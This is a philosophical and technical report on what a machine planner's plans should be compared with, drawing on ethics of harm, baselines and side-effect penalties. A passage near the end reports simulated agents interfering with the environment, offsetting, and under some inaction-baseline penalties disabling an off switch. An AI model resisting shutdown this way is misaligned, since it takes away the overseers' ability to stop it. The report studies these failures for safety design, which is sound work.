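Most actions also have effects that no one could list as possible outcomes. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of both people's journeys, which delays others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds almost always change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does, good or bad, is a consequence of the help.

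Some philosophers have hoped that such effects fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the action grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out almost exactly. Suppose that helping brings a foreseeable gain of 1, followed by 10,000 independent effects that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The sum of these 10,000 effects will, on average, be about 80 away from zero. The chance that helping improves the world is then only about 50.4 per cent, although the expected change is still +1.

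If Beneficence requires actual improvement, people can almost never be confident of meeting it, because their plans have unforeseeable effects. If it requires a probability of improvement well above one half, it forbids nearly everything, including helping an old lady across the road. Requiring expected improvement works better, because unforeseeable effects don't affect the expected improvement as long as they are as likely to follow from helping as from not helping.

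James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), objects to that last step. As Greaves explains, that step relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. In its general form the principle contradicts itself. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth.

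Greaves thinks a restricted version of the principle survives. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her leads to one. She calls such cases *simple* cluelessness and thinks they pose no real problem. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

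In *complex* cluelessness, we have reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Estimates of its benefits focus on the young children it saves, but saving them also affects population size, which may be good or bad for others. Foreign charities that run health services may also reduce the pressure on governments to provide them. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

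Greaves suggests that people in this position may need a set of probability functions in place of a single one. The three rules she considers for choosing with such a set all concern maximising, but each has a counterpart for Beneficence:

- If a plan must improve expected goodness on every function in the set, the rule may forbid giving out bednets.
- If improvement on one function is enough, the rule permits giving them out, but it might also permit taking them away, since some functions may predict that saving lives does more harm than good.
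- If the functions disagree, it may be indeterminate whether the plan is permissible.

Greaves finds indeterminacy the most promising way to explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable, though she is tentative about it. It doesn't help a planner much, because EP either returns a plan or doesn't. Requiring agreement among all the functions would also affect much more than charity. Greaves notes that choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine involve similar conflicts of reasons, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. (A separate argument, about whether long-run effects make nearly every action a wrongful harm, concerns the moral standing of inaction.)

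### Making a difference under risk

People often describe their aim as making a difference rather than making the world better. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) ask whether these aims are the same. They define the difference an agent makes as how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing. Beneficence requires this difference to be greater than zero.

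Making a large difference doesn't imply that the outcome is good. Suppose Jon can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he saves six people and fourteen die. If it is mild, he saves two and one dies. He makes a bigger difference in the severe landslide, but it would be perverse to hope for one. Within a single choice without uncertainty, the option that makes the biggest difference also has the best outcome, because subtracting the same baseline from every outcome leaves their order unchanged. Likewise, under uncertainty, the option with the largest expected difference has the highest expected value.

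The two aims can lead to different choices when people are averse to risk in the difference they make. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Mustafa, who thinks each of two charities has an even chance of doing no good. He may split his money between them to reduce the risk of achieving nothing, even if he expects one charity to do slightly more good. Another donor, Evie, may prefer global health to preventing human extinction because her donation would almost certainly make no difference to the risk of extinction. Both choices reduce the risk that the donor's own money does no good, but not the risk to the world as a whole.

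To show that this kind of caution can conflict with benevolence, Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss. With one quantity they leave variable set at 2, the outcomes are:

| Option | Goodness on heads | Goodness on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

Suppose option A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal chances, and B leaves it at 10 or 22. B has *stochastic dominance* over A because it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some. Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person would always respect stochastic dominance. But suppose that doing nothing would leave the world at 0 in the case where B yields 22, and at 10 in the case where B yields 10. If A always adds 10 to that baseline, it is certain to make a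 difference of 10, while B makes a difference of 22 or none. Someone who values a difference by its square root gives A a score of 3.16 and B an average of 2.35, and so chooses A, the worse prospect for the world.

The example counts against requiring a plan to improve on the baseline however the uncertainty turns out, a version of Beneficence that may look safe. This version permits A but forbids B, because on heads B is no better than the baseline. It would forbid B even if the outcome on tails were a thousand times better. Requiring expected improvement permits both, with expected gains of 10 for A and 11 for B.

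People who are each cautious about the difference they make can also do less good as a group. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to a tenth of a life, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one succeeds. If Rio and Renzo are each averse enough to making no difference, both choose the safe project, for a net gain of 3.8 lives. Had both chosen the risky one, they would have saved four lives for certain.

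Greaves and colleagues find the same pattern when people avoid unknown probabilities rather than known risks. They conclude only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, not that they are always immoral. They admit that their argument from group failure isn't entirely conclusive. Someone could insist that benevolent people may be prone to such failures, although Greaves and colleagues find that position unattractive. The argument from stochastic dominance doesn't depend on how anyone else behaves.

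A designer can still make a planner cautious about bad outcomes for the world. The planner should adjust the goodness of each whole outcome for risk before comparing the plan with the baseline. Taking the square root of each whole outcome's goodness gives A an average of 3.82 and B an average of 3.93. Both are better than doing nothing, which scores 1.58, and B is better than A.

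## Choosing what the plan is compared with

A measure of goodness gives a plan a score, but Beneficence also requires a baseline to compare that score with. The baseline could be the state of the world when the plan begins or the expected result of doing nothing, and a plan can be better than one without being better than the other.

### Better than before, or better than otherwise

Suppose this time that none of the ten people in the burning office would get out without help. All ten are unhurt when the robot arrives. They will stay unhurt if it leads them out, but the fire will injure them all if nobody acts.

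| Baseline | Unhurt in the baseline | Unhurt after evacuation | Improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 10 | 10 | no |
| The same later moment, if nobody acts | 0 | 10 | yes |

*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* uses a model in which nothing changes unless the robot acts, so these baselines are identical. That is why the improvement rule forbade evacuation in the published example.

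The remedy is to change the model and keep the inequality. A designer can add the spread of the fire as an outside event, which happens whether or not the robot moves, and choose one date T at which to score both courses of events. Beneficence then becomes:

If π ∈ EP(Π, s0), then g(state at T after π) > g(state at T after ∅).

The fire now burns during the null plan as well, so evacuation scores 10 against 0.

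*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the world by the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each action of an AI agent has its own set of probabilities, and a separate set describes a world in which nobody deploys the agent. The *baseline value* is the expected sum of rewards in that world, with later rewards counting for less. The paper uses this value as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance.

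Their toy example shows that this threshold can be far from the value of the starting state. The world is a point on a 48-by-48 grid. One square is the best place to be and another is the worst, and the reward depends on the distance to each. People have already brought the world fairly close to the best square, and they move it one step closer about four times out of five. If the world stayed where it was when the agent became available, the rewards would add up to about 4.1. Continued human activity adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. An agent that achieved a total of 6 would therefore improve on the starting state but do worse than people would have done without it.

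A pass mark doesn't tell us how bad a failure is. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value, as Marklund and colleagues point out, but it hasn't caused a catastrophe. They therefore add a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*. This is the expected value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as one that picks a state at random at every step. Writing V∅ for the baseline value and V⊥ for the orthogonal value, they call a performance V *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

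V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In the grid example, V⊥ is 0, so with η = 1/2 an agent is catastrophic if it achieves 3.9 or less. The scale makes sense only if V∅ is higher than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, because people have usually arranged the world to suit themselves, but they admit that contrived exceptions exist.

### Jamieson and Elliot's four candidates

Jamieson and Elliot consider four baselines for their principle. The first is the value of the world at T1, the time of the action. If that value is N, a right action must leave the world at T2 with a value of at least N+1, where 1 stands for the smallest possible gain.

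Comparing the world after a plan with the world before it fails when the world is changing for other reasons. Suppose the world's value is 100 before the agent acts and would rise to 150 if the agent did nothing. A vandal who destroys 40 units leaves the world at 110 and passes the test. Suppose instead that the world is collapsing and its value would fall to 20. A rescuer who saves 60 units leaves it at 80 and fails. Jamieson and Elliot conclude that this baseline makes an agent's success depend on natural disasters and other people's behaviour. In a note they suggest that this difficulty may be indirect evidence that the classical utilitarians held a view like theirs. Bentham and Mill mostly expected things to get better, so they may never have asked what such a view would require in a declining world.

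The second candidate is the value of the world at T2 if the agent does not act at all. It corrects both verdicts, since the vandal's 110 is less than 150 and the rescuer's 80 is more than 20. Jamieson and Elliot think it captures the guiding idea of their view, that we should add a candle to the light in a bright world and light one against the darkness in a dark world.

They still reject doing nothing as the baseline, for two reasons. First, it makes a plan's permissibility depend on what counts as not acting. This is a problem for consequentialists, who usually deny that the difference between acting and failing to act matters in itself. Second, they consider a case in which the world will improve if the agent does nothing and get worse if she does anything. They think the principle would require her to choose the least bad action, when she should obviously do nothing.

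That doesn't seem to follow. The least bad action still leaves the world below the baseline, so the principle forbids it along with all the others. A strict test does, though, leave this agent with no permitted option, because doing nothing can't be better than itself.

The third candidate is the value of the world at T2 if the agent did not exist. Jamieson and Elliot mean a world from which she has disappeared, rather than one in which she was never born. The effects of everything she has already done remain, but her disappearance has no effects of its own, such as people mourning her.

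Jamieson and Elliot raise one objection to this candidate. Suppose the world would have a value of N without a kind woman, and that her natural inclinations would lead her to raise it to N+2. If she suppresses them and raises it only to N+1, she still meets the condition. They offer two replies. The first uses their efficiency condition, which requires the best result for a given effort. She must produce N+2, since holding back her kindness probably takes at least as much effort as acting on it. The second accepts the verdict and says that N+2 would have been better than morality requires. Only the second reply is available when holding back saves effort, as it may well for a kind nurse at the end of a double shift.

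The fourth candidate is meant to deal with the kind woman directly by including her inclinations in the baseline. An agent must then improve on what she would have done anyway. This is hard to apply, partly because some people are naturally inclined to do what they think is right, and it's unclear whether such moral motives should count as inclinations. Jamieson and Elliot mainly object that the standard is most demanding for the best people. Gandhi would have to do better than he usually does, while the fraudster Bernard Madoff would only have to show a little common decency. If the world would be at 100 without Madoff and at 60 after his usual conduct, he could meet the standard by leaving it at 61.

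They briefly consider replacing each person's inclinations with what we could reasonably expect of a generic agent. But any standard for what is reasonable would be arbitrary, which was their objection to satisficing. They settle on the third candidate, the world without the agent.

All four baselines can differ in a single case. In the fire, suppose again that everyone is unhurt at the start and that nobody gets out if the robot stands still. If the building had no robot, its owner would have hired a fire warden, who would have led six people out. The robot's default routine would be to sound the alarm, and four people would escape. Suppose also that a plan would get five people out.

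| Baseline | Unhurt in the baseline | Plan that saves five |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 10 | fails |
| The robot does nothing | 0 | passes |
| The robot does not exist | 6 | fails |
| The robot follows its default routine | 4 | passes |

The third row depends on how we read Jamieson and Elliot's stipulation that the agent's absence has no effects of its own. The warden is there only because the robot is not, so a strict reading would remove him, and the baseline would drop to 0. Imagining the world without the robot would then differ very little from imagining that it stays motionless, so the third candidate would not really escape the complaint about acting and not acting. On a looser reading, the two baselines stay distinct, but the verdict on a plan depends on who would have taken the agent's place.

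### What doing nothing amounts to

Philosophers who study harm face a similar choice. Many hold that an action harms someone if it leaves that person worse off than in some baseline case, but they disagree about which case to use. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman draws three lessons about what makes a good baseline. He writes about one person's welfare rather than overall goodness, but most of his argument also applies to Beneficence.

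A baseline should hold outside factors constant. In a case called Slow Decline, a disease makes a patient feel worse and worse. A doctor's treatment slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The patient feels worse after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment has helped him. Comparing him with his earlier state mixes the effects of the treatment with those of the disease. Medical researchers avoid this by comparing patients who received a treatment with patients who did not.

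If the treatment causes a second disease, that disease is not an outside factor. The baseline should leave it out, because the patient wouldn't have developed it without the treatment.

Immerman uses another case to argue that we can't isolate the agent's contribution by looking only at what the action causes, and must also consider what would have happened otherwise. A distracted driver is about to hit you, and I push you out of the way, so that you fall and skin your knee. My push causes only an injury, but it counts as a benefit because without it the car would have hit you.

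Immerman's second lesson is that the baseline should replace the action with something neutral. The most popular comparative account of harm compares what happened with what would have happened if the action had not occurred. In a well-known counterexample by Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Without the anger-management classes he has been taking, Knight would have dismembered Phil. On the popular account, the choking doesn't harm Phil because the alternative was worse. Immerman thinks the problem is that dismembering someone is not a neutral point of comparison.

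This lesson is a reason not to use an automated planner's default behaviour as the baseline. A worse default would make it easier for a new plan to pass, giving the planner the same kind of advantage Madoff had.

The third lesson concerns what "neutral" means. Immerman concludes that the baseline must allow for harm that someone had a duty to cause. This rules out a moral sense of "neutral", in which the baseline is the agent doing her duty and no more. That baseline works in Knight's case, because he might have done his duty by nodding calmly at Phil, and choking is clearly worse than a nod. But suppose a dog is about to attack a toddler, and the child's father can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog. The father has done his duty, so on this account he has not harmed the dog, which Immerman finds plainly wrong.

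Another reason to avoid a moral baseline is that the beneficence condition is supposed to help determine which plans are permissible. If the baseline were the least an agent may permissibly do, a designer would need to know what is permissible before applying the condition.

Immerman ends up with the *worse than nothing* account, on which an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. This gives the right verdict in each of his cases. Without the treatment the patient would have declined faster, without the choking Phil would have been fine, and without the rock the dog would have been uninjured.

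Harm to a person can be measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to them, but this baseline can mislead when we assess overall goodness. Immerman imagines someone who bops you on the shoulder. If she had done nothing to you, she would have pestered the person beside you. That is a reasonable baseline for your welfare, but for overall goodness it includes a harm to your neighbour, which makes the bop look better than it was. The baseline for Beneficence therefore has to be a case in which the agent does nothing to anyone.

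Taken literally, doing nothing is impossible for a person, since even breathing uses up a little of the oxygen in the room. Immerman mentions two looser readings: doing virtually nothing, or neither harming nor benefiting anyone. The second is of little use in a formula for Beneficence, because we would need a baseline to tell what counts as a harm or a benefit. The first leaves borderline cases unclear, but a designer can make it precise for a particular machine, for instance by defining the null plan as sending no commands to the motors.

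### Whether any baseline makes an act good

Norcross doubts that any baseline can show an act to be good or bad in itself. In *Good and bad actions* (1997) he argues that consequentialists can judge an action only as better or worse than possible alternatives. His book *Morality by Degrees* (2020) includes a case of ten people trapped in a burning building. An agent can bring them out one at a time, but each trip is difficult, dangerous and unpleasant. She rescues nine and then stops, exhausted and burned, although she could have saved the tenth. It seems absurd to call her rescue bad. But if an act is good when the world would have been worse without it, whether her rescue was good depends on what she would have done instead. Rescuing nine is better than rescuing eight and worse than rescuing ten. Norcross thinks that once we have made all such comparisons, there is no further fact about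 whether the rescue was good.

Norcross argues against treating rescuing nobody as the natural comparison. He imagines a machine with a hundred buttons, numbered from 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button within thirty seconds, a victim will suffer excruciating pain. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to 0, which prevents it entirely. An agent who has stumbled on the experiment presses 99. The victim suffers slightly less than he would have if she had done nothing or had never come in, so on either baseline she has benefited him. Norcross finds this unbelievable, since she could have spared him all of the pain just as easily.

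He proposes that "harm" and "benefit" always involve a comparison with an appropriate alternative, which varies with the conversation. Suppose that a father's will leaves his son half the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited everything, but he has treated his father badly and deserves nothing. We can truly say that the will harmed him if we are discussing his plans for the whole estate, and that it benefited him if we are discussing how he treated his father.

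*Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the comparison with an inactive or absent agent. Eggleston agrees with Norcross that the Knight case defeats a third reading, which compares the act with whatever the agent would most likely have done instead. But he thinks we can condemn the person who pressed 99 and still say that she slightly benefited the victim. Only a monster would choose 99 over 0, but that is a judgement about her and her reasons.

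Eggleston supports this with a reversed version of the case. If Angela presses no button, Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure. Button 99 reduces the pleasure slightly, and button 0 removes it. Angela presses 99. Reasoning like Norcross's would imply that she benefited Vincent, since he had nearly as much pleasure as possible and she could have left him with none. It seems more natural to say that she harmed him a little, by taking away some of the pleasure he would have had.

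Eggleston then adds eleven buttons to the original machine. Button 100 has the same result as pressing nothing, and buttons 101 to 110 make the pain progressively worse. If pressing 99 was a harm on the original machine, it is odd to still call it a harm when ten buttons now leave the victim worse off than pressing nothing would. But if it has become a benefit, the verdict has changed only because someone installed buttons that nobody pressed. With inaction as the baseline, pressing 99 is a small benefit on both machines.

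In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross replies that he would call pressing 99 a harm on both machines, because button 0 is still the appropriate alternative in almost any conversation. He also draws an objection from Eggleston's own defence. If pressing 99 is a benefit but the choice is just as terrible, then knowing that it is a benefit doesn't help us judge the choice, and we only need to know what every button does.

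His most useful reply here is a new version of the case. Another person, Back-Up, is nearby and wanders off only because the agent is already at the controls. Otherwise, Back-Up would have taken over and pressed 0. With the victim's pain scored from 0 to 100, the two baselines Eggleston defends now imply opposite verdicts.

| Baseline | Pain in the baseline | Pain after pressing 99 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
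| Agent present but inactive | 100 | 99 | slight benefit |
| Agent absent | 0 | 99 | severe harm |

Norcross points out that at most one of them can be the correct account of harm, though Eggleston had defended both equally. The case also supports the inactive agent as the baseline for a planner that is already running, because the planner can stand still but can't arrange never to have been switched on. The absent agent is the better baseline for the earlier question of whether to install the machine at all, since its owner can choose to use someone else. The no-deployment baseline of Marklund and colleagues applies to that question.

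Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects, as Norcross reports it, that reasonable people can disagree about which alternative is appropriate, and that Norcross's theory gives no guidelines for settling this. Two people might agree about every fact and comparison in the burning building, yet one calls the rescue good and the other calls it bad because they disagree about whether the agent should have gone back for the last person. Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that "the action is good" means that it is good in contrast with the relevant alternatives. Norcross replies that this is very close to his own view. He compares the disagreement about the rescue to one about whether LeBron James is tall, in which both people measure him against professional basketball players but disagree about the minimum height to expect of them.

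Beneficence is still meaningful if Norcross is right. "This plan is better than doing nothing" specifies what the plan is compared with, so he can accept that it is true or false. He would object only if someone concluded that the plan is therefore good, and Beneficence doesn't say so, because it is only a necessary condition. But his argument does mean that, since a plan is better than some alternatives and worse than others, defenders of Beneficence need to explain why being worse than doing nothing in particular should rule a plan out.

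His contextualism can't supply the baseline for a planner, because a permissibility function receives a menu and a starting situation, and there is no conversation to make one alternative salient. Someone has to specify the baseline in advance. If it is fixed at inaction, new options don't change the verdict on old ones, an advantage that Eggleston's extra buttons illustrate.

### Plans of several steps

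Comparing a plan with doing nothing also requires choosing when the inaction starts. In one of Immerman's examples, a man poisons your drink, changes his mind, and knocks the glass out of your hand, which startles you and causes a minor injury. Immerman counts the knock as a benefit because his baseline covers only the period of the action, and by then the poison is in the glass. If we judge both steps as one plan, the baseline is a world without poison, and the plan has injured you without any benefit to offset it.

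Researchers on AI safety met this problem when they tried to stop artificial agents from causing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by collecting rewards. They subtracted a penalty from the reward at each step, so that the agent received

r − β · d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tried several measures of deviation. Their own, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one, because it puts more states out of reach. They combined these measures with three baselines.

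The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent with a relative-reachability penalty measured from this baseline therefore took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. On their scale, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, this agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

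The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and it behaved almost perfectly in the restaurant. In a second simulation, however, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation. With many versions of the penalty, the agent would collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*.

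The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done everything the same but then done nothing instead of taking its last action. Each action incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work later. With this baseline, the agent left the vase safe under every version of the penalty.

Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the world unfolds with the action and without it, assuming the agent does nothing further in either case. The vase breaks in the first case and survives in the second, and the agent is penalized for the difference.

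These results don't transfer directly to Beneficence, which requires a plan to improve the world instead of penalizing changes to it. An agent penalized for every deviation has a reason to let the rescued vase break. Under Beneficence, an intact vase raises the plan's score. The sushi is a problem only if g counts an eaten dish as a loss, which a sensible measure wouldn't do.

The choice between the baselines still matters for an improvement test, but for other reasons. Suppose a vase is worth 50 and a cup 10. Both are whole at the start, and the vase will break if nobody takes it off the belt. In a separate case, a patient's welfare is 6 and will stay there without an operation. If a surgeon cuts him open and then stops, his welfare falls to 1. If she goes on to repair the damage, it rises to 8. Suppose also that the stepwise test requires each step, if the agent does nothing after it, to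 lead to a better world than stopping just before it.

| Plan | Better than the start? | Better than doing nothing throughout? | Is every step better than stopping before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the vase off the belt | no (60 against 60) | yes (60 against 10) | yes |
| Take the vase off, then smash the cup | no (50 against 60) | yes (50 against 10) | no (50 against 60 at the second step) |
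| Cut the patient open, then repair the damage | yes (8 against 6) | yes (8 against 6) | no (1 against 6 at the first step) |

Under the inaction baseline, a plan that does a lot of good can include some pointless damage and still pass, as when the vase makes up for the smashed cup. The stepwise baseline rules out smashing the cup, but it also rules out surgery and any other plan in which an early step does harm that only a later step makes worthwhile. To forbid smashing the cup but allow surgery, a designer would have to ask whether the harmful step contributes to the rest of the plan, and neither baseline contains that information.

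Krakovna and colleagues point out another weakness of stepwise inaction. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it stops acting at any moment. It would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Requiring strict improvement at each step has the opposite problem. Even a careful turn of the wheel ends in a crash if the agent does nothing afterwards, so the test may reject careful steering as well as careless steering.

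They suggest a better idea of inaction for such cases, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define without knowing the task. It also brings back a version of Jamieson and Elliot's fourth candidate, since the baseline is now normal behavior and someone has to decide what is normal. For a plan that begins with the car parked, it seems simpler to apply the inaction baseline to the whole journey, so that doing nothing means staying at home, which is safe and easy to define.

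The choice of baseline also affected whether agents would let people switch them off. In a further simulation, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. With the starting-state baseline, it didn't disable the switch under any of the penalties. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses in what it could reach or achieve, but not when the penalty also counted gains. Like the penalty that counts only losses, beneficence rules out only results that are too low, so a designer can't rely on it to protect an off switch unless g gives the switch some value.

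*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises actions that greatly change how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals. It replaces the fixed penalty weight β with one that is adjusted while the agent is running, and it provides formal guarantees about how often violations occur. Adjusting the weight can make an agent more or less cautious, but someone still has to decide which changes count as effects of its actions.

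### Two official rules

Governments have used both kinds of baseline. In Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to compare a proposed regulation with their best assessment of how the world would look without it. This no-action baseline includes changes that would happen anyway, such as growth in a market. England chose a before-and-after test for its biodiversity net gain rule, which began to apply to major building developments in February 2024. The habitat a developer provides must be worth at least 10 per cent more than the habitat on the site before development.

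Suppose a meadow is worth 100 units of habitat but is deteriorating, and would be worth 60 in thirty years if nobody built there. A development that leaves 90 units is 30 units better than the no-action baseline, but it fails the English rule, which requires 110. If the meadow is instead recovering and would reach 130 on its own, a development that leaves 112 units satisfies the English rule, even though wildlife ends up with less habitat than if nobody had built there.

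The no-action baseline is the comparison Beneficence requires, but it depends on a forecast, and a developer would benefit from a pessimistic one. An ecologist can survey a meadow's present state. But a landowner could lower its value by clearing the site before the survey, so the English rule uses the habitat's value before the damage if someone has degraded it without planning permission since 30 January 2020.

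## Combining the condition with independence and welfare conditions

Many rules satisfy Beneficence, including one that permits nothing. A designer who wants a usable rule has to add other conditions, and some of the obvious additions contradict Beneficence or one another.

To see which combinations are possible, suppose the starting situation is fixed and there are only three plans, a, b and c. Measured against doing nothing, which scores 0, they score g(a) = 5, g(b) = 10 and g(c) = −3. Any non-empty set of these plans can be a menu, so there are seven possible menus. A plan might be missing from a menu because the robot has a broken part or because the planning program stopped searching too early.

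Besides Beneficence, this section uses four conditions from *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*. The starting situation is fixed, so we can write EP(Π) for the plans EP permits from menu Π. A ∩ B is the set of plans in both A and B, A ⊆ B means that every plan in A is also in B, and |Π| is the number of plans in Π.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
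|---|---|---|
| Independence | EP(Π) ∩ Π′ ⊆ EP(Π′) | If EP permits a plan in one menu, it permits that plan in every menu that contains it |
| Maximal Welfare | If π ∈ EP(Π) and π′ ∈ Π, then g(π′) ≤ g(π) | No plan in the menu has more goodness than a permitted one |
| Aggregationism | If π ∈ EP(Π), π′ ∈ Π and g(π) ≤ g(π′), then π′ ∈ EP(Π) | If EP permits a plan, it permits every plan in the menu that is at least as good |
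| Non-emptiness | If \|Π\| ≥ 1, then \|EP(Π)\| ≥ 1 | Every menu with plans in it has at least one permitted plan |

Limarga and colleagues prove in an online supplement which of their five principles satisfy each condition. The proofs below were worked out for this report and concern what the conditions imply in combination. They also hold for any larger finite number of plans.

### A fixed list of plans

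A permissibility function picks some, all or none of the plans in each of the seven menus, so there are 4,096 possible functions. Beneficence alone rules out all but 256 of them, and Independence alone rules out all but eight.

This is because EP satisfies Independence exactly when there is a fixed list of plans, L, such that EP(Π) = Π ∩ L for every menu Π. Suppose first that EP satisfies Independence, and let L contain every plan that EP permits in at least one menu. Then EP never permits a plan outside L, and by Independence it permits each plan in L in every menu that contains it. Conversely, if such a list exists, whether EP permits a plan doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. With three plans, there are eight possible lists, including the empty one.

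A program that works from a fixed list can assess each plan as soon as the planner finds it, and never has to withdraw permission for a plan because the planner later finds another one. The drawback is that it can't reject a plan on the grounds that a much better one is available, and the main moral objections to Independence stem from this.

Beneficence removes c from the list, because EP would otherwise permit c in some menu even though c is worse than the baseline. In general, a rule satisfies both conditions exactly when it works from a fixed list that contains only improvements. Four lists remain in the example: {a, b}, {a}, {b} and the empty list. The list {a} is strange because it permits an improvement of 5 but forbids an improvement of 10.

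Aggregationism excludes that list. Suppose π is on L and π′ is at least as good. EP permits π in the menu {π, π′}, so Aggregationism requires it to permit π′ as well, and π′ must also be on L. L therefore contains every plan above some threshold of goodness and none below it. Beneficence adds that every plan on L must be better than the baseline.

Three lists are left. The list {a, b} gives the improvement rule, {b} results from requiring an improvement of at least 8, and the empty list results from a threshold that no plan reaches. Beneficence, Independence and Aggregationism together therefore don't single out the improvement rule.

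This is a problem for the way Limarga and colleagues validate their principles. The rule "improve by at least 8" has both Independence and Beneficence, the two properties that are supposed to distinguish "Hedonism". With a richer set of plans, it even matches "Hedonism" on all fifteen properties in their table:

- It has Independence, Beneficence and Aggregationism, as just shown. It also has Consequential Equivalence, because plans that end in the same state are equally good, and Aggregationism then gives them the same verdict.
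- It satisfies the six conditions from choice theory that "Hedonism" satisfies, since every rule based on a fixed list does.
- It lacks Maximal Welfare (if another plan scores 9, the rule permits both that plan and b), Non-emptiness, Harmlessness and the two responsibility properties.

A programmer who typed 8 where 0 belonged would get no warning from the table.

### What singles out the improvement rule

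A designer can exclude the higher thresholds by requiring EP to permit something whenever the menu contains an improvement. We can call this *Conditional Non-emptiness*:

If some π ∈ Π has g(π) > g(∅), then |EP(Π)| ≥ 1.

The improvement rule is the only rule that satisfies Beneficence, Independence and Conditional Non-emptiness. By the first two conditions, EP permits an available plan exactly when it is on a fixed list, and that list contains only improvements. For any improvement x, Conditional Non-emptiness requires EP to permit something from the menu {x}. Since x is the only plan on that menu, x must be on the list.

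None of the three conditions is redundant. Without Beneficence, a rule could permit every plan. Without Independence, a rule could permit only the best plan, provided that plan is better than the baseline. Without Conditional Non-emptiness, a rule could require a plan to improve on the baseline by at least 8.

The proof depends on menus that contain a single plan. If b were available to the robot whenever a was, every menu that contained an improvement would contain b, and the list {b} would satisfy all three conditions. The proof still works if the null plan is added to every menu. In the menu {∅, a}, Beneficence forbids ∅ because it only equals the baseline, so EP still has to permit a.

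Conditional Non-emptiness brings back the claim that improvement is sufficient. If g counts survivors and the surgeon's only available plan is to kill one patient for the organs, Conditional Non-emptiness requires EP to permit the killing. Someone who accepts Beneficence only as a necessary condition should therefore reject Conditional Non-emptiness, or apply it only after other moral rules have removed plans like the surgeon's from the menu.

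### Removing plans and adding them

Economists have long used a weaker relative of Independence, which Herman Chernoff proposed in 1954. Limarga and colleagues take their version from Lindström (2022), in *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. The *Chernoff condition* is

If Π′ ⊆ Π, then EP(Π) ∩ Π′ ⊆ EP(Π′).

This is the formula for Independence with a restriction in front. If EP permits a plan, it must still permit that plan when other plans are removed from the menu, but it may no longer permit it when new plans are added.

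*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) illustrates the Chernoff condition with a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A customer who can have apple or blueberry pie chooses apple, but switches to blueberry when cherry is also available. This violates the condition because the customer chooses blueberry from all three pies but not from apple and blueberry alone.

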